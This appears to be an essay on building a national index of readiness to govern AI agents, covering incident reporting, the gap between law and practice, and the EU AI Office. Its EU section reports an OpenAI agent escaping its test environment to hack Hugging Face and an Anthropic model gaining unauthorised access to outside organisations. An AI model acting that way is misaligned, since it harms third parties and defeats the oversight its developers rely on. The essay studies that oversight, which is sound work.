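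Singapore's government has its own guidance for organisations that want to deploy agents responsibly, which the digital ministry announced in January (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which the country's infocomm authority revised in May, covers four areas: limiting risks in advance, making humans accountable, technical controls, and what end users need to know. IMDA comes closer to redress than Casper and Mindermann do, because it wants organisations to give users a human contact for when an agent malfunctions or makes a decision they dispute. That is still much less than a refund. Because the framework is guidance, it is evidence that Singapore has given advice, not that companies have followed it.

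The table below adds public bodies to the division of labour that Casper and Mindermann propose.

| Function | Who is responsible | One sign that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Developers issue credentials; deployers keep a register of their agents | The tax office traces a filing to one agent and the person it acted for |
| Limits on authority | Deployers set them; developers make them enforceable | An agent tries a forbidden payment and fails, whatever its instructions |
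| Logs and audit | Developers build the logs; deployers protect them | An outside auditor reconstructs a past transaction from the records alone |
| Monitoring | Deployers, using checks that run independently of the agent | Staff notice an unusual run of filings and record what they did about it |
| Incident reporting | Developers and deployers report; a public authority receives the reports | The authority warns other users after one company's report |
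| Interruption | Whoever controls the system the agent runs on; a public authority for a whole product | Somebody stops a running agent and reverses its last actions |
| Liability and redress | Deployers or sellers compensate; a court or consumer authority settles disputes | A person whom an agent harmed gets compensation |
| Interaction among many agents | Within one system, whoever coordinates the agents; between companies, nobody yet | Two companies test their agents together and fix a fault that neither agent had alone |

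Pre-release testing, which covers the principles of validated deployment and adversarial resilience, has no row because a test checks whether the limits, the monitoring and the off switch work, though a builder could reasonably add one. Human oversight spans several rows. The obvious indicator, how often an agent asks for approval, is a poor one because it would favour products that ask constantly, and Casper and Mindermann report that users who see too many requests start to approve them without looking. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers override an agent and how long they take to respond, which would reveal reviewers who approve everything within seconds.

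The last row is the hardest to assign. In one of IMDA's examples, a company's customer-support agent offers refunds to close complaints quickly while its revenue-protection agent blocks them, and the company can resolve the conflict because it runs both. In another, pricing agents at competing companies watch each other's prices and settle on higher ones without being told to collude, which no single deployer can fix. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo from a 2026 workshop with the Brookings Institution, concludes that current frameworks can't deal with the risks that arise when different actors' agents interact.

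The newsletter AI Frontiers published several proposals after a workshop in August 2026, including IDs for agents and "model deployment cards" that would report how agents behave after release. But most countries would probably score 0 on this row today in a fair index. Index builders will be tempted to leave the row out because there is far more material on permissions and logins, which security engineers have worked on for decades.

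### Parts that need not rise together

Suppose the consultants score 40 countries on the eight functions and find that redress barely correlates with anything else. A statistician might suggest dropping it. Whether that is good advice depends on whether readiness causes its indicators or consists of them.

A pupil's ability in arithmetic causes her answers to twenty sums. Statisticians call such a construct reflective, because the indicators reflect it. In symbols:

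xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

Here η is her ability, xᵢ is her mark on question i, λᵢ is how strongly ability affects that mark, and εᵢ is luck. If everything is on a standard scale and the errors are independent of ability and of each other, any two questions should correlate at λᵢ × λⱼ, so two questions each with a λ of 0.8 should correlate at 0.64. A question that correlates with none of the others has a λ near zero, so it isn't testing arithmetic. The examiner can drop it because the other nineteen still measure the same ability.

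A formative construct consists of its indicators. A person's stress over the past year might consist of a divorce, a redundancy and a bereavement:

η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + γ₃x₃ + ζ

The γs are weights, and ζ is whatever the three events leave out. The equation doesn't require the events to be correlated. A researcher who dropped bereavements because they correlate weakly with redundancies would be measuring something other than stress.

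Governance readiness is mostly formative, meaning that its components create readiness rather than result from it. A country becomes readier when it sets up an office to hear complaints about agents, even if it has no rules on logging. A competent civil service may help with both. Redress should therefore stay in the index even if it has zero correlation with the other components.

Dropping it would also change the results a lot. The ministry's country tied with its neighbour at 61 only because it scored 20 for putting harm right, which pulled its average down. Without that part, its score rises to 75 while the neighbour, which scored 61 on everything, stays at 61, so the country that is worse at helping victims leads by 14 points.

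The Worldwide Governance Indicators use a reflective model, which makes sense for combining several surveys about bribery. If the consultants applied it to the eight functions, redress would get a tiny weight because its scores don't track the others, and the consultants would effectively drop it without having decided to.

Some parts of a readiness index are reflective, however. If three lawyers rate whether the regulator can suspend a foreign product, their ratings should agree, and a lawyer who disagrees with the other two may have misread the statute.

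Weak correlations can also support an argument about what an indicator measures. Adcock and Collier describe how Bollen first argued that voter turnout measures participation, not democracy, and then cited its low correlation with measures of democracy as evidence. They also note that when an indicator is supposed to capture a neglected side of a concept, a very high correlation with existing measures suggests that it adds nothing.

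This lets a builder keep an indicator that correlates weakly with the others, such as the number of fixed telephone lines, by arguing that readiness is formative. Correlations can't settle whether the indicator belongs, so the definition of readiness has to be specific enough to exclude telephone lines.

### Whose readiness?

A score has to belong to a specific party, and the table names developers, deployers, public authorities and whoever coordinates the agents. A developer's score describes the product as it ships. It provides little information about any one customer, because customers configure products differently. IMDA describes how the drug company MSD confines other vendors' agents to those vendors' own platforms by default, while another customer could give the same agents broad access to its data.

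Test results don't transfer well either. Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026) argue in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI* that many existing AI evaluations are a poor fit for systems that act over time and interact with users and their surroundings. A deployer's score averages over many agents, so it can hide a dangerous one. Deciding whether to switch on a particular agent therefore requires a score for that deployment.

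The shared protocols that let agents reach tools and each other, such as the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic developed, need their own assessment. If a protocol can't carry proof of who authorised an agent, a hotel dealing with that agent can't check, however careful the deployer is. Casper and Mindermann think that the governance properties of these protocols are coming to matter as much as their technical ones. Protocols belong to no country, so a weakness in one should appear in a score for that protocol and not in 190 national scores.

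The ministry wants a country score, but the consultants may add data on companies because it is often easier to find. If they give half the weight to public institutions and half to companies' safety practices, they have to decide which companies belong to each country.

If a country's score includes the companies whose products its residents use, almost every country will be scored on the same companies, since nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues examined run on three American model families. Suppose those companies average 60 and count for half the score. Three countries whose institutions score 30, 50 and 70 would then score 45, 55 and 65 overall. The weakest country gains 15 points without doing anything, and the gap between the weakest and the strongest halves.

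If index builders assign developers to countries by headquarters, a country whose institutions score 30 and whose one excellent developer scores 90 averages 60. A country with no developer and institutions that score 50 gets a 50 and ranks lower, although its residents can use the same product and have a better regulator to complain to.

The parts of an agent ecosystem can be spread across countries, as they are in Singapore's government. GovTech, the agency that builds its digital services, gave its staff the coding agents Windsurf and GitHub Copilot in October 2025 and Claude Code in April 2026. American companies make all three, but Singaporean officials use them on Singaporean systems. GovTech controls much of this setup. In the first phase, it kept the agents away from critical systems and blocked connections to outside tools, but it has no such control over the underlying models. Agents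 could also amplify threats across borders, and Partnership on AI's *AI Agents & Global Governance* lists election interference and disruption to critical infrastructure as examples.

Company data can still be useful if the consultants convert them into facts about the country. For example, instead of rating how well a developer keeps logs, they could record whether the regulator can get those logs within a week. This is harder when the developer is based abroad, and the score should reflect that. The consultants could also take a random sample of agents at work in local hospitals and banks and report the share that staff can stop, which is a national figure because the agents are deployed in the country. Everything else about developers, deployers and protocols belongs in separate profiles next to the country score and should not be averaged into it.

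### Should governance match AI development?

The AGILE Index sensibly holds that governance should match a country's level of AI development. A country whose companies train the largest models needs officials who can inspect that training, but a country with no such companies should not lose points for lacking those officials.

But adding up pillars doesn't measure how well governance matches development. High-income countries average 48 on the development pillar and 57 across the other three, so by this crude comparison their governance is 9 points ahead of their development. Middle-income countries average 24 and 52, a lead of 28 points. If governance should keep up with development, the middle-income countries are doing better. Yet they score lower on an equally weighted total, because development raises the total even when governance doesn't improve.

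Comparing the pillars this way is also problematic, because a point on one may not be equivalent to a point on another. Scoring the gap would be a mistake too, because a country could then raise its score by driving its AI researchers abroad.

The principle also fits agents badly because a country's exposure to them depends on what its people use, and anyone with an internet connection may be able to use an agent from a company on another continent. A better principle would be that governance should match the agents in use and what they can do. A country with no AI industry whose farmers let agents trade on their behalf needs limits on the agents' authority and a route to compensation as much as the United States does.

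Adcock and Collier suggest a way to adapt indicators to each country. They describe a study of political participation in five countries that used party membership as the measure in four of them and campaign work in the United States, where joining a party means something different. The consultants could likewise ask about inspecting training runs only where companies train models, but ask about redress everywhere. Adcock and Collier insist that researchers justify such adjustments case by case. That matters here because a government has an incentive to get every difficult indicator declared inapplicable.

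### Do wealth and AI capability belong in the score?

The best argument for including what index builders call enabling conditions is that rules need people and money to work. A regulator without engineers can't make sense of an agent's logs, whatever powers the statute gives it. The methodology of the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) covers enabling conditions, among other things, on the grounds that broader conditions shape whether governance that respects rights is possible in practice.

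A similar argument applies to AI capability. A country with its own AI researchers can test agents without relying on the vendor, and a country where a developer has its headquarters can summon the developer's executives.

Wealth helps to cause governance but isn't part of it. If income goes into the score, a rich country gets points for agent governance before it has governed any agents, and a poor country with a working complaints office loses points for being poor. Nobody could then use the index to find out whether richer countries govern agents better, because income would already be part of the score. Governments couldn't do much with the result either, since they can't act on advice to become richer in their next budget.

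To decide whether a condition belongs in the score, I would imagine that it changes while everything else stays the same, and ask whether the country could still stop a faulty agent tomorrow. If the regulator's engineers all resign, it can't, so they belong in the score. If national income falls by a tenth but the regulator keeps its staff and budget, the country can still stop the agent, so I would leave income out, along with broadband, university rankings and computing power for the same reason.

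Hosting a developer is the hard case because the regulator might well lose its power to compel the country's only AI company if that company moved abroad. But the consultants can score that power directly by asking whether the regulator can get an order obeyed. This also gives credit to a country that has no AI companies but can compel foreign ones through its market or a treaty.

Some enabling conditions help predict future readiness. A rich country with no regulator for agents could probably build one within a couple of years, while a poor one might not manage it. But the ministry defines readiness as only what is in place now, so this potential shouldn't count toward the score. The consultants could publish income and AI capability next to the score, so that the ministry can compare its country with others of similar means, and use statistical tests to check whether the score reflects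 wealth anyway. If a rich country then gets a 0 for redress, readers will see from its income that lack of money isn't the reason.

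## Which indicators show that institutions work, and not only that rules exist?

The ministry's consultants will find laws much more easily than evidence that anyone has used them. Statutes are published on government websites, and two coders who read one will usually agree on whether it requires agent providers to report incidents. Finding out whether anybody reads the reports takes longer. Lawyers use the terms de jure for what the rules provide and de facto for what happens in practice, and the difference between the two is the implementation gap. Since the ministry defined readiness as capacity that exists now, it should worry about the score of 95 for rules within its total of 61. If that score is entirely de jure, a country could get it even if nobody there had ever opened an incident report about an agent.

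### Copying the form without the function

*Building State Capability* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2017) describes isomorphic mimicry, in which a government copies the form of an institution that works elsewhere without acquiring its function. Part of the idea comes from biology, where predators avoid some harmless snakes because they have the stripes of venomous ones. The rest comes from the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell, who argued in 1983 that organisations in the same field grow alike because resemblance earns them legitimacy, whether or not it improves their work.

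Mimicry lasts because governments can get money for it. A foreign donor can't easily see whether a procurement office prevents fraud, but can check that the office exists and that its statute follows a good model. The government passes the statute and receives the money, and officials who prefer to work unobserved carry on as before. This can happen without bad faith, since a minister may sincerely copy a foreign law and then discover that copying the text did not reproduce the staff, courts and habits that made it work abroad.

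In the late 2000s Global Integrity, an American non-profit that compared countries' anti-corruption systems, gave Uganda almost full marks for its anti-corruption laws. But it also found that Uganda's gap between law and practice was one of the widest in its sample.

The same thing can easily happen in agent governance. Singapore's framework and the EU's AI Act are public, so any ministry could adapt them into a respectable agent law within a year or so, long before it had hired an engineer who can read an agent's logs. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock also warn against "premature load bearing", which means giving a new institution more work than it can handle, so that it fails and loses credibility. A data protection office with six staff would probably fail this way if it suddenly became responsible for every agent incident in the country. An index that counts laws and mandates would record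 the office's new responsibility as progress on the day the law passed.

### Measuring practice directly

For its former Doing Business ranking, the World Bank asked lawyers and other experts how long a procedure would take a standard firm that followed the rules. In the Bank's Enterprise Surveys, managers reported how long the procedure had taken them. Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared the two for construction permits, operating licences and import clearance in *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (2015).

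Legal times were a poor guide to how long firms actually waited. Many firms got a construction permit much faster than the law implied, and waits varied so much within a country that the national average described few firms. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett argue that when rules are strict and the state is too weak to enforce them, the rules become a starting point for negotiation. A well-connected firm can then get its permit in a week while a competitor waits for months.

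An index builder can't correct for the implementation gap by taking the same number of points off every country's legal score, because the law does not predict the size of the gap. Differences between firms matter for agents too. An authority might answer a bank's incident report the same afternoon and never answer a shop owner's, and its average response time would not show this.

Few people have the experience with agents that such surveys rely on. An experiment avoids this problem because the researchers create the experience themselves. For *Letter Grading Government Efficiency* (2014), Alberto Chong, Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer sent ten letters to nonexistent businesses in each of 159 countries, with a return address in the United States. An international postal convention obliges countries to return such letters, so the rule was the same everywhere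 and any difference between countries had to come from practice.

About 60 percent of the letters came back, taking more than six months on average. All ten came back from 21 countries, including Canada, Norway, Algeria and Uruguay. None came back from 16 countries, including Russia. An expert rating postal services by reputation would probably have put Algeria well below Canada.

The experiment measures one modest service, and some letters may have been lost outside the country being tested. Ten letters is also a small sample. If six come back, the underlying return rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 80 percent. But the method has a great advantage for a new field such as agent governance, because it doesn't require opinions from experts who have no evidence to base them on.

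### Separate scores for law and practice

Global Integrity used paired questions to assess law and practice separately. For example, its researchers assessed whether citizens had a legal right to government information and whether, in practice, they got answers to their requests within a reasonable time. They answered the legal questions yes or no, worth 100 or 0. They scored the practice questions 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, with written descriptions of what a country had to do to earn the main scores. Each country received one score for its legal framework and another for implementation, and the difference was its implementation gap.

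The ministry's consultants could write agent indicators the same way, asking first whether the law obliges providers to report serious incidents to an authority, and then whether the authority has followed up the incidents that became public. The results should include both answers, because the gap between them is misleading on its own. A country with no law and no practice has a gap of zero, and a government could close its gap by repealing the law.

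B-READY, the World Bank's successor to Doing Business, scores rules separately from their implementation. It rates ten topics in the life of a firm, from business entry to insolvency, on three pillars. The regulatory framework pillar covers the rules. The public services pillar covers what the state provides to make the rules usable, such as an online register or a working court system. The operational efficiency pillar covers how easily firms get through the process, and relies largely on surveys of firms. In the first edition, which covered 50 economies in 2024, countries averaged about two-thirds of the available points for their rules and only about half for public services.

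That middle pillar is useful for agents because it covers what a division into law and practice can miss. Before a reporting duty can lead to a good response to an incident, somebody has to build a form and a database and schedule staff to answer reports, including on Sundays. The survey-based pillar is harder to copy because there are too few experienced respondents, so an agent index would have to rely on tests like the one with the letters.

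### How the Global Index on Responsible AI scores policy

Among AI indices, the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* has some of the best evidence on implementation. For 17 policy topics, such as children's rights and redress, its researchers in 135 countries looked for a government framework (a law, policy, strategy or guideline) and for initiatives that put it into effect. Where a country had an active framework on a topic, they found at least one such initiative in 55 percent of cases (45 percent in the Global South). On children's rights, 55 countries have frameworks, and the researchers found evidence of implementation in 27 of them.

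The real gap may be wider, because a country needs only one initiative of any kind to count. The researchers found the most common kind, training courses and workshops, in 70 countries. Of the 104 countries with an active framework, only 28 had an independent oversight body and 22 had a system for monitoring and evaluation. But the researchers could count only public evidence, which probably understates implementation in poorer countries, since they often publish less.

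The scoring gives implementation much less weight than these findings would suggest. Each policy topic is worth up to 22 points, which the methodology of the *Global Index on Responsible AI* adds up as follows:

points = type of document (up to 12) + regulatory scope (up to 1) + consultation (up to 1) + operational provisions (up to 1) + thematic coverage (up to 1) + 2 × number of initiatives (up to 3)

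A binding law gets the full 12 points for its type and a guideline gets 7. A country with a binding law therefore scores five points higher on type than a country with only a guideline, even if the law names no implementing body, contains no monitoring provisions and has led to no initiatives, while the second country's government has launched three initiatives to apply its guideline.

| Component | Binding law, nothing done | Guideline, three initiatives |
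|---|---|---|
| Type of document | 12 | 7 |
| Applies across sectors | 1 | 1 |
| Stakeholder consultation | 1 | Not collected |
| Operational provisions | 0 | Not collected |
| Covers all themes of the topic | 1 | 1 |
| Initiatives | 0 | 6 |
| Total out of 22 | 15 | 15 |
| On the index's 0–100 scale | 68 | 68 |

The two countries tie, assuming that both documents apply to the state and to private companies and that neither exempts defence and security. If the first country's legislature had named an implementing body, the country's score would rise by only half a point out of 22, because the point for a law's operational provisions is the average of two yes-or-no questions, one about the body and one about monitoring. Setting up the body could also count as an initiative, which would earn two points, the same as a workshop.

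When researchers record two frameworks on a topic, the country gets the mean of their scores. A country whose law earns the maximum of 16 framework points would therefore fall to 12.5 if the researchers also recorded a guideline worth 9, even though implementation often begins with a guideline that explains the law to the companies it covers.

There is a case for rewarding binding law so heavily. Guidelines carry no penalties, and a government can cancel a training programme in its next budget, but a person with enough money can sometimes enforce a statute in court without a regulator's help. When a framework covers a topic, the document is non-binding in 78 percent of cases in the Global South, compared with 42 percent in the North. The index's builders reasonably want their scores to reflect that difference, but they acknowledge that they don't assess whether the measures work.

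But 12 out of 22 points for the type of document is far too many for an index of readiness for agents, which has a different purpose. A country can even earn document points from abroad. The researchers accepted the EU's AI Act and two older EU laws as binding evidence on ten topics for the EU countries they assessed. The Act accounts for 51 of the 76 gains in enforceability since the first edition. The evidence cutoff was 30 September 2025, ten months before the European Commission could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which most agents run on.

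### What documents can establish

Scoring documents is legitimate if the builder is clear about it. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) present a method for comparing AI policy in seven countries and the EU on 25 criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. Every score has to cite the provision that supports it, and they state that the scores describe what a country's policies provide "on paper". They acknowledge that a carefully drafted law can score well while its enforcement is weak, and that an effective institution with few published rules can score badly.

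The method also scores legal force separately from the quality of the content. On the sub-criterion for legal force, the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each get a 5, while Singapore's detailed but voluntary guidance would get a 2. Singapore can still score higher on other measures for explaining a practice clearly.

The most useful idea to borrow is the distinction between "absent" and "not scorable". An evaluator gives a 1 only if a defined search supports the conclusion that a provision does not exist. If the search is inconclusive, the evaluator leaves the item unscored, and publishes the share of items scored. This distinction matters even more for practice than for laws, because authorities publish their statutes but often keep their case files closed.

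Prabhakar and colleagues call their category for institutional capacity, enforceability and resources "Effectiveness and Feasibility", so readers who see a high score there will wrongly assume that somebody measured effectiveness. They have not yet tested the method on complete sets of national policies with several evaluators.

Close reading of documents can reveal a good deal about whether a rule could work at all. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, studied places that have no developer of the most advanced models but still influence how people use them, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, the UK and the EU. They treat a duty to report serious incidents as a chain with four links:

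- an addressee, the body that receives the report
- a trigger, the event that requires one
- a period, the deadline for sending it
- a consequence for failing to report

A study of twenty jurisdictions, not including the United States or China, found 27 provisions that require or recommend some form of incident reporting. Only three of them state both a time limit for reporting and a consequence for failing to report. Ten of the jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. Of the twenty, only the EU currently requires providers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

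The number of documents was a poor guide to whether institutions work. Singapore has 13 relevant instruments with 27 provisions. Its framework for generative AI recommends that companies report incidents above a threshold, but nobody has set that threshold. Israel has three instruments with eight provisions. Under one of them, financial institutions are to report suspicions raised by generative AI or deepfakes through the existing channel for suspected money laundering. That channel already has staff and a legal regime behind it, so Israel's few lines of guidance probably do more than Singapore's much longer framework. But the Israeli channel would not pick up an agent that deleted a hospital's records, because the deletion would not suggest money laundering.

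Schwab and colleagues identified 144 public bodies, 31 of which exist specifically for AI. Only four of these 31 have enforcement powers, and one of the four exists only in a Kenyan bill. No AI safety institute in the sample can compel a company to change a model. An index can give points for having such an institute, because the ability to find problems is valuable, but it shouldn't score this as the ability to stop them.

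A rule's legal status can also understate its force in practice. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, yet a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", because their government contracts depend on it. In the United Arab Emirates, the central bank's guidance is formally advisory, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. Schwab and colleagues learned this from interviews and expert reviews, and note that their own coding could not have detected it. Because legal status can differ from practice, an index that awards most of its points for binding law would place Japan too low, just as Global Integrity's legal score placed Uganda too high.

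### Protection that never reaches the household

A regulator can have a law, staff and a full caseload and still be out of reach for most people. Albayaydh and Flechais (2026), in *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth*, call this the "last-mile governance gap". They start from fieldwork on smart homes in Jordan, which has a data protection law and a national cybersecurity strategy. In the homes they studied, residents and visitors often did not know that devices were recording them, and had no accessible way to use any rights the law gave them. The person who bought and configured the device made the decisions, which also affected children and domestic workers.

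Albayaydh and Flechais then checked whether official assessments record this. They read 15 published country reports based on the Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model, a widely used instrument that rates national institutions after workshops with officials, companies and civil society groups. Twelve of the reports contained clear evidence that official reporting channels existed but that people rarely used them, could not reach them or faced a confusing number of them. The other three contained partial evidence.

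Institutions had weaknesses in both wealthy and poorer countries. In Switzerland, the assessors found so many public authorities accepting reports that users might struggle to find the right one. In Kosovo, the data protection authority lacked the resources for its mandate. In the Gambia, people the assessors consulted did not trust the regulator's hotline as the right place to report.

The evidence has weaknesses. Albayaydh and Flechais did the initial coding with AI assistance and checked it themselves, without an independent second coder, and they did not sample the reports at random. Their experience running these assessments helps them see the blind spots but may have led them to expect what they found. The result is still plausible, because people who design reporting channels seldom have to use them.

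Agents will probably make it harder for redress to reach the people affected. A visitor can at least see a camera on the wall, but someone whose landlord uses an agent to screen tenants may never learn that it rejected them. To find out whether redress works, the consultants have to include people who did not choose or configure the agent and have never heard of the regulator.

Albayaydh and Flechais propose a small household survey that asks whether residents can name one right they have and one place to report a concern. They also propose a mystery-shopper test, in which a researcher poses as an ordinary resident, tries to file a complaint, and records how many steps it takes and whether it is free. This test could begin before agent incidents become common, because it does not require many people to have complained already.

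### A ladder of evidence for incident reporting

The consultants could rank these kinds of evidence in levels, with separate levels for each function of agent governance. Incident reporting is a good place to start, because some places already have laws and institutions for it that outsiders can test.

The lowest rung is a rule, which the consultants can check against the four links that Schwab and colleagues describe. They should record each link separately, because a missing link may be deliberate. India's guidelines, for example, attach no penalty to the proposed AI incident database so that companies will report more freely. For the same reason, aviation authorities have long protected pilots who report their own mistakes. The consultants can only learn from the higher rungs whether leniency brings in more reports than fines do.

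The next level is a body that receives the reports and can act on them, so a ministry mailbox with no power to demand logs would not qualify. Budget and staff come after that. The consultants should count only people who work on incidents and have the skills to investigate an agent, since a large authority may have hundreds of employees and none who can tell a faulty permission setting from a stolen password.

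The fourth rung is cases handled. Like a count of suspension orders, a raw count of cases would reward a country for having faulty agents, and an authority with no cases may be inactive or may have had no incidents to handle. A better indicator starts from incidents that became public by another route, such as the press, a company's own announcement or an incident database, and records what share the authority followed up and how quickly. The World Internet Conference's assessment already covers whether an authority has warned about, investigated or corrected a specific agent product. Checking those actions against a list of known incidents would also show which cases the authority ignored.

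The strongest indicator is how an authority responds to a test report. False reports could waste the time of people who handle emergencies and may be illegal, so the consultants could report real but minor faults, such as an agent that booked the wrong date and would not cancel. They could also ask a willing developer to submit a report as an exercise, with the knowledge of the head of the authority but not the staff on duty. An automatic acknowledgement shouldn't count as a response, but a sensible question, a referral to the right office or a warning to other users should. Different senders, such as a bank, a small shop and a domestic worker, should try the same channel.

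A country can reach a higher rung without meeting the lower ones. An authority that answers test reports well must have staff, whether or not it publishes a budget. A Japanese ministry might handle cases effectively without a binding rule. The consultants should therefore record each rung separately and accept evidence for a higher one even if a lower one is empty. A missing law still matters because companies that cooperate now could stop later. Where public records have no information, the consultants should follow Prabhakar and colleagues and write "not scorable" instead of "no".

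### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The EU is a good test of the ladder because its rules are among the strongest in the world and its enforcement powers are only four months old. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand information from providers and evaluate their models. The Commission can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the market, and impose fines.

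The Act's rule on incident reporting is nearly complete, but it lacks a deadline. Providers of models with systemic risk, which are the most capable ones, must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" or face fines. That wording makes the first days and weeks hard to police. Schwab and colleagues go further, arguing that a duty without a stated period has no point at which a company can breach it, but a company that stayed silent for six months would have trouble defending the delay. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets a schedule for companies that have signed it.

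The EU also has the AI Office, the only evaluation body Schwab and colleagues examined that can act on its findings. There is less evidence about the Office's resources. It has invited bids for outside technical help, and METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, holds a contract to support the Office's methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI. This shows that the Office is buying expertise, but an index would also need to measure how many of the Office's own staff could investigate an incident on short notice.

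Two incidents from the summer of 2026 provide the first evidence of how the AI Office handles cases. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was published on 14 October, about ten weeks after the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect. The AI Office had asked both companies for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the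 models.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by 6 December the Commission was "currently assessing" the two companies' replies. Formal investigations could open that month, with possible fines of up to 3 percent of a company's yearly sales.

| Rung | What to look for | EU, general-purpose models, 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Addressee, trigger, period, consequence | All except a fixed period |
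| Body | An authority that can demand information and order changes | AI Office and Commission |
| Budget and staff | People and money for investigating incidents | Contracts for outside help; staff for incidents not scorable |
| Cases handled | Share of known incidents followed up, and how fast | Requests to both companies by mid-October; formal investigations still pending |
| Response to a test report | A useful answer to a report from outside | No test known |

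This activity puts the EU well ahead of jurisdictions with only a rule. The AI Office asked both companies for more than they had volunteered, as a working regulator would. However, it seems to have acted on incidents that the companies had already disclosed, so these cases show that it follows up known incidents but do not establish that the reporting duty brings unknown ones to light. There are also only two cases, and both involved companies so prominent that ignoring them would have been embarrassing. A smaller provider with an unpublicised incident would be a better test.

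The cases may even expose a gap at the lowest rung. *"AI must remain under human direction"* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Both agents escaped during testing, and some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption applies to such testing. If they are right, the EU's reporting duty doesn't apply while a company is testing an agent, which is when some of the most dangerous incidents may happen. The consultants should mark the trigger as disputed, with a date, and revise it once the Commission or a court settles the question.

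Index builders also need to decide how the EU's AI Office should affect the scores of individual member states. France and Germany, for example, have no reporting duty of their own and rely on EU law. Giving every member state full credit for the AI Office would raise 27 scores because of one institution, but giving them none would ignore protection that their residents have. The best solution is to report the AI Office once, separately, and to apply the ladder again to what each national authority does.

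National authorities matter most to ordinary users. The AI Office supervises the companies that provide the models, but a shop owner whose agent filed a false tax return needs someone to sort out a fine and a refund. The consultants could only find out whether anyone would do this by filing a complaint with the national authority and waiting for the answer.

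## Where does the evidence come from, and how far can the coding be trusted?

Filing test complaints in 40 countries would take the consultants months, so they will have to get most of their evidence from faster sources. They can use six kinds, and each leaves out something that matters for agents.

| Source | What it can show | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Rules, formal powers, the safeguards that companies describe | Whether anyone follows them; anything unpublished | Coders' time |
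| Self-reports by companies and governments | Internal practice | Whatever the respondent prefers to leave out | Cheap to request, but few reply |
| Expert coders | Practice that leaves no document | Countries or topics that no expert knows well | Several experts for every country and question |
| User surveys | Whether people know of a remedy and got one | Harm that people never noticed | Very large samples |
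| Administrative records | What an authority did and how fast | People who never complained | Little money, but the authority controls access |
| Direct tests | What happens when somebody uses the system | Everything outside the test | Time and legal advice in every country |

Surveys are expensive because few people have had trouble with an agent yet. Suppose 2 percent of adults had a dispute last year over something an agent did. A survey of 1,000 adults would reach about 20 of them. If 10 of those got their money back, the true share of people with disputes who did could be from 28 to 72 percent. Narrowing that range to five points either way would take about 400 people with disputes, or about 20,000 interviews.

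Administrative records cover every case that reached the authority, but not cases where, for example, a shop owner gave up halfway through the complaint form. They also depend on what each authority counts, so one that logs every phone call will look busier than one that logs only signed complaints.

Self-reports and tests can contradict each other. Many websites have a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. Anthropic says its bots respect it, but Staufer and colleagues found reports from site operators that the bots appeared to ignore their preferences. Perplexity, which makes an AI browser, publishes the names its software uses when visiting websites, but the internet company Cloudflare documented undeclared Perplexity crawlers that used generic names to get around blocks. A tester could check either company's account by running a website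 and logging its visitors.

### Coding 30 agents from documents

The AI Agent Index 2025 is a good example of document coding because Staufer and colleagues published their procedure in detail. They filled in 45 fields for each of 30 products, 1,350 in total, using documentation, websites, demos and papers, and ran no experiments. For example, they recorded that 20 of the products have a documented way to pause or stop the agent, but did not test whether the agents stop.

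Seven team members did the coding, each taking a group of fields across all 30 products. The same person therefore judged every stop button. This keeps the standard consistent, but a coder who misunderstands a field will repeat the error for every product.

At least one other member of the team reviewed each entry. They found discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 fields, less than 3 percent, and resolved them by discussion. This is reassuring, but it doesn't measure how often two people would reach the same answer independently. Reviewers are more likely to agree with an answer they have already seen than to reach it themselves from a blank field. Many fields also leave little room for dispute, such as where a company is incorporated.

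Simple agreement can mislead even when coders work separately. Suppose two coders check 100 countries for a duty to report agent incidents, and each answers "no" 90 times. If they had distributed their answers at random, they would still agree on about 82 countries. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, takes account of this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

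If the two coders agreed on 90 countries, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, which is mediocre. The consultants should get two people to code a sample independently and publish kappa for each indicator, because an average over all indicators could hide one that the coders found unclear.

Staufer and colleagues also had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, search for primary sources on each field and propose a corrected entry, which a person then checked. They don't report how often the model's entries differed from those of the original coders. The model wasn't an independent coder either, because its instructions included the existing entry.

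Finally, they gave the developers four weeks to send corrections. Only 23 percent responded, and only four of the 30 made substantive comments. The consultants should therefore not count on companies to correct mistakes in the coding, or treat silence as confirmation.

### When a search finds nothing

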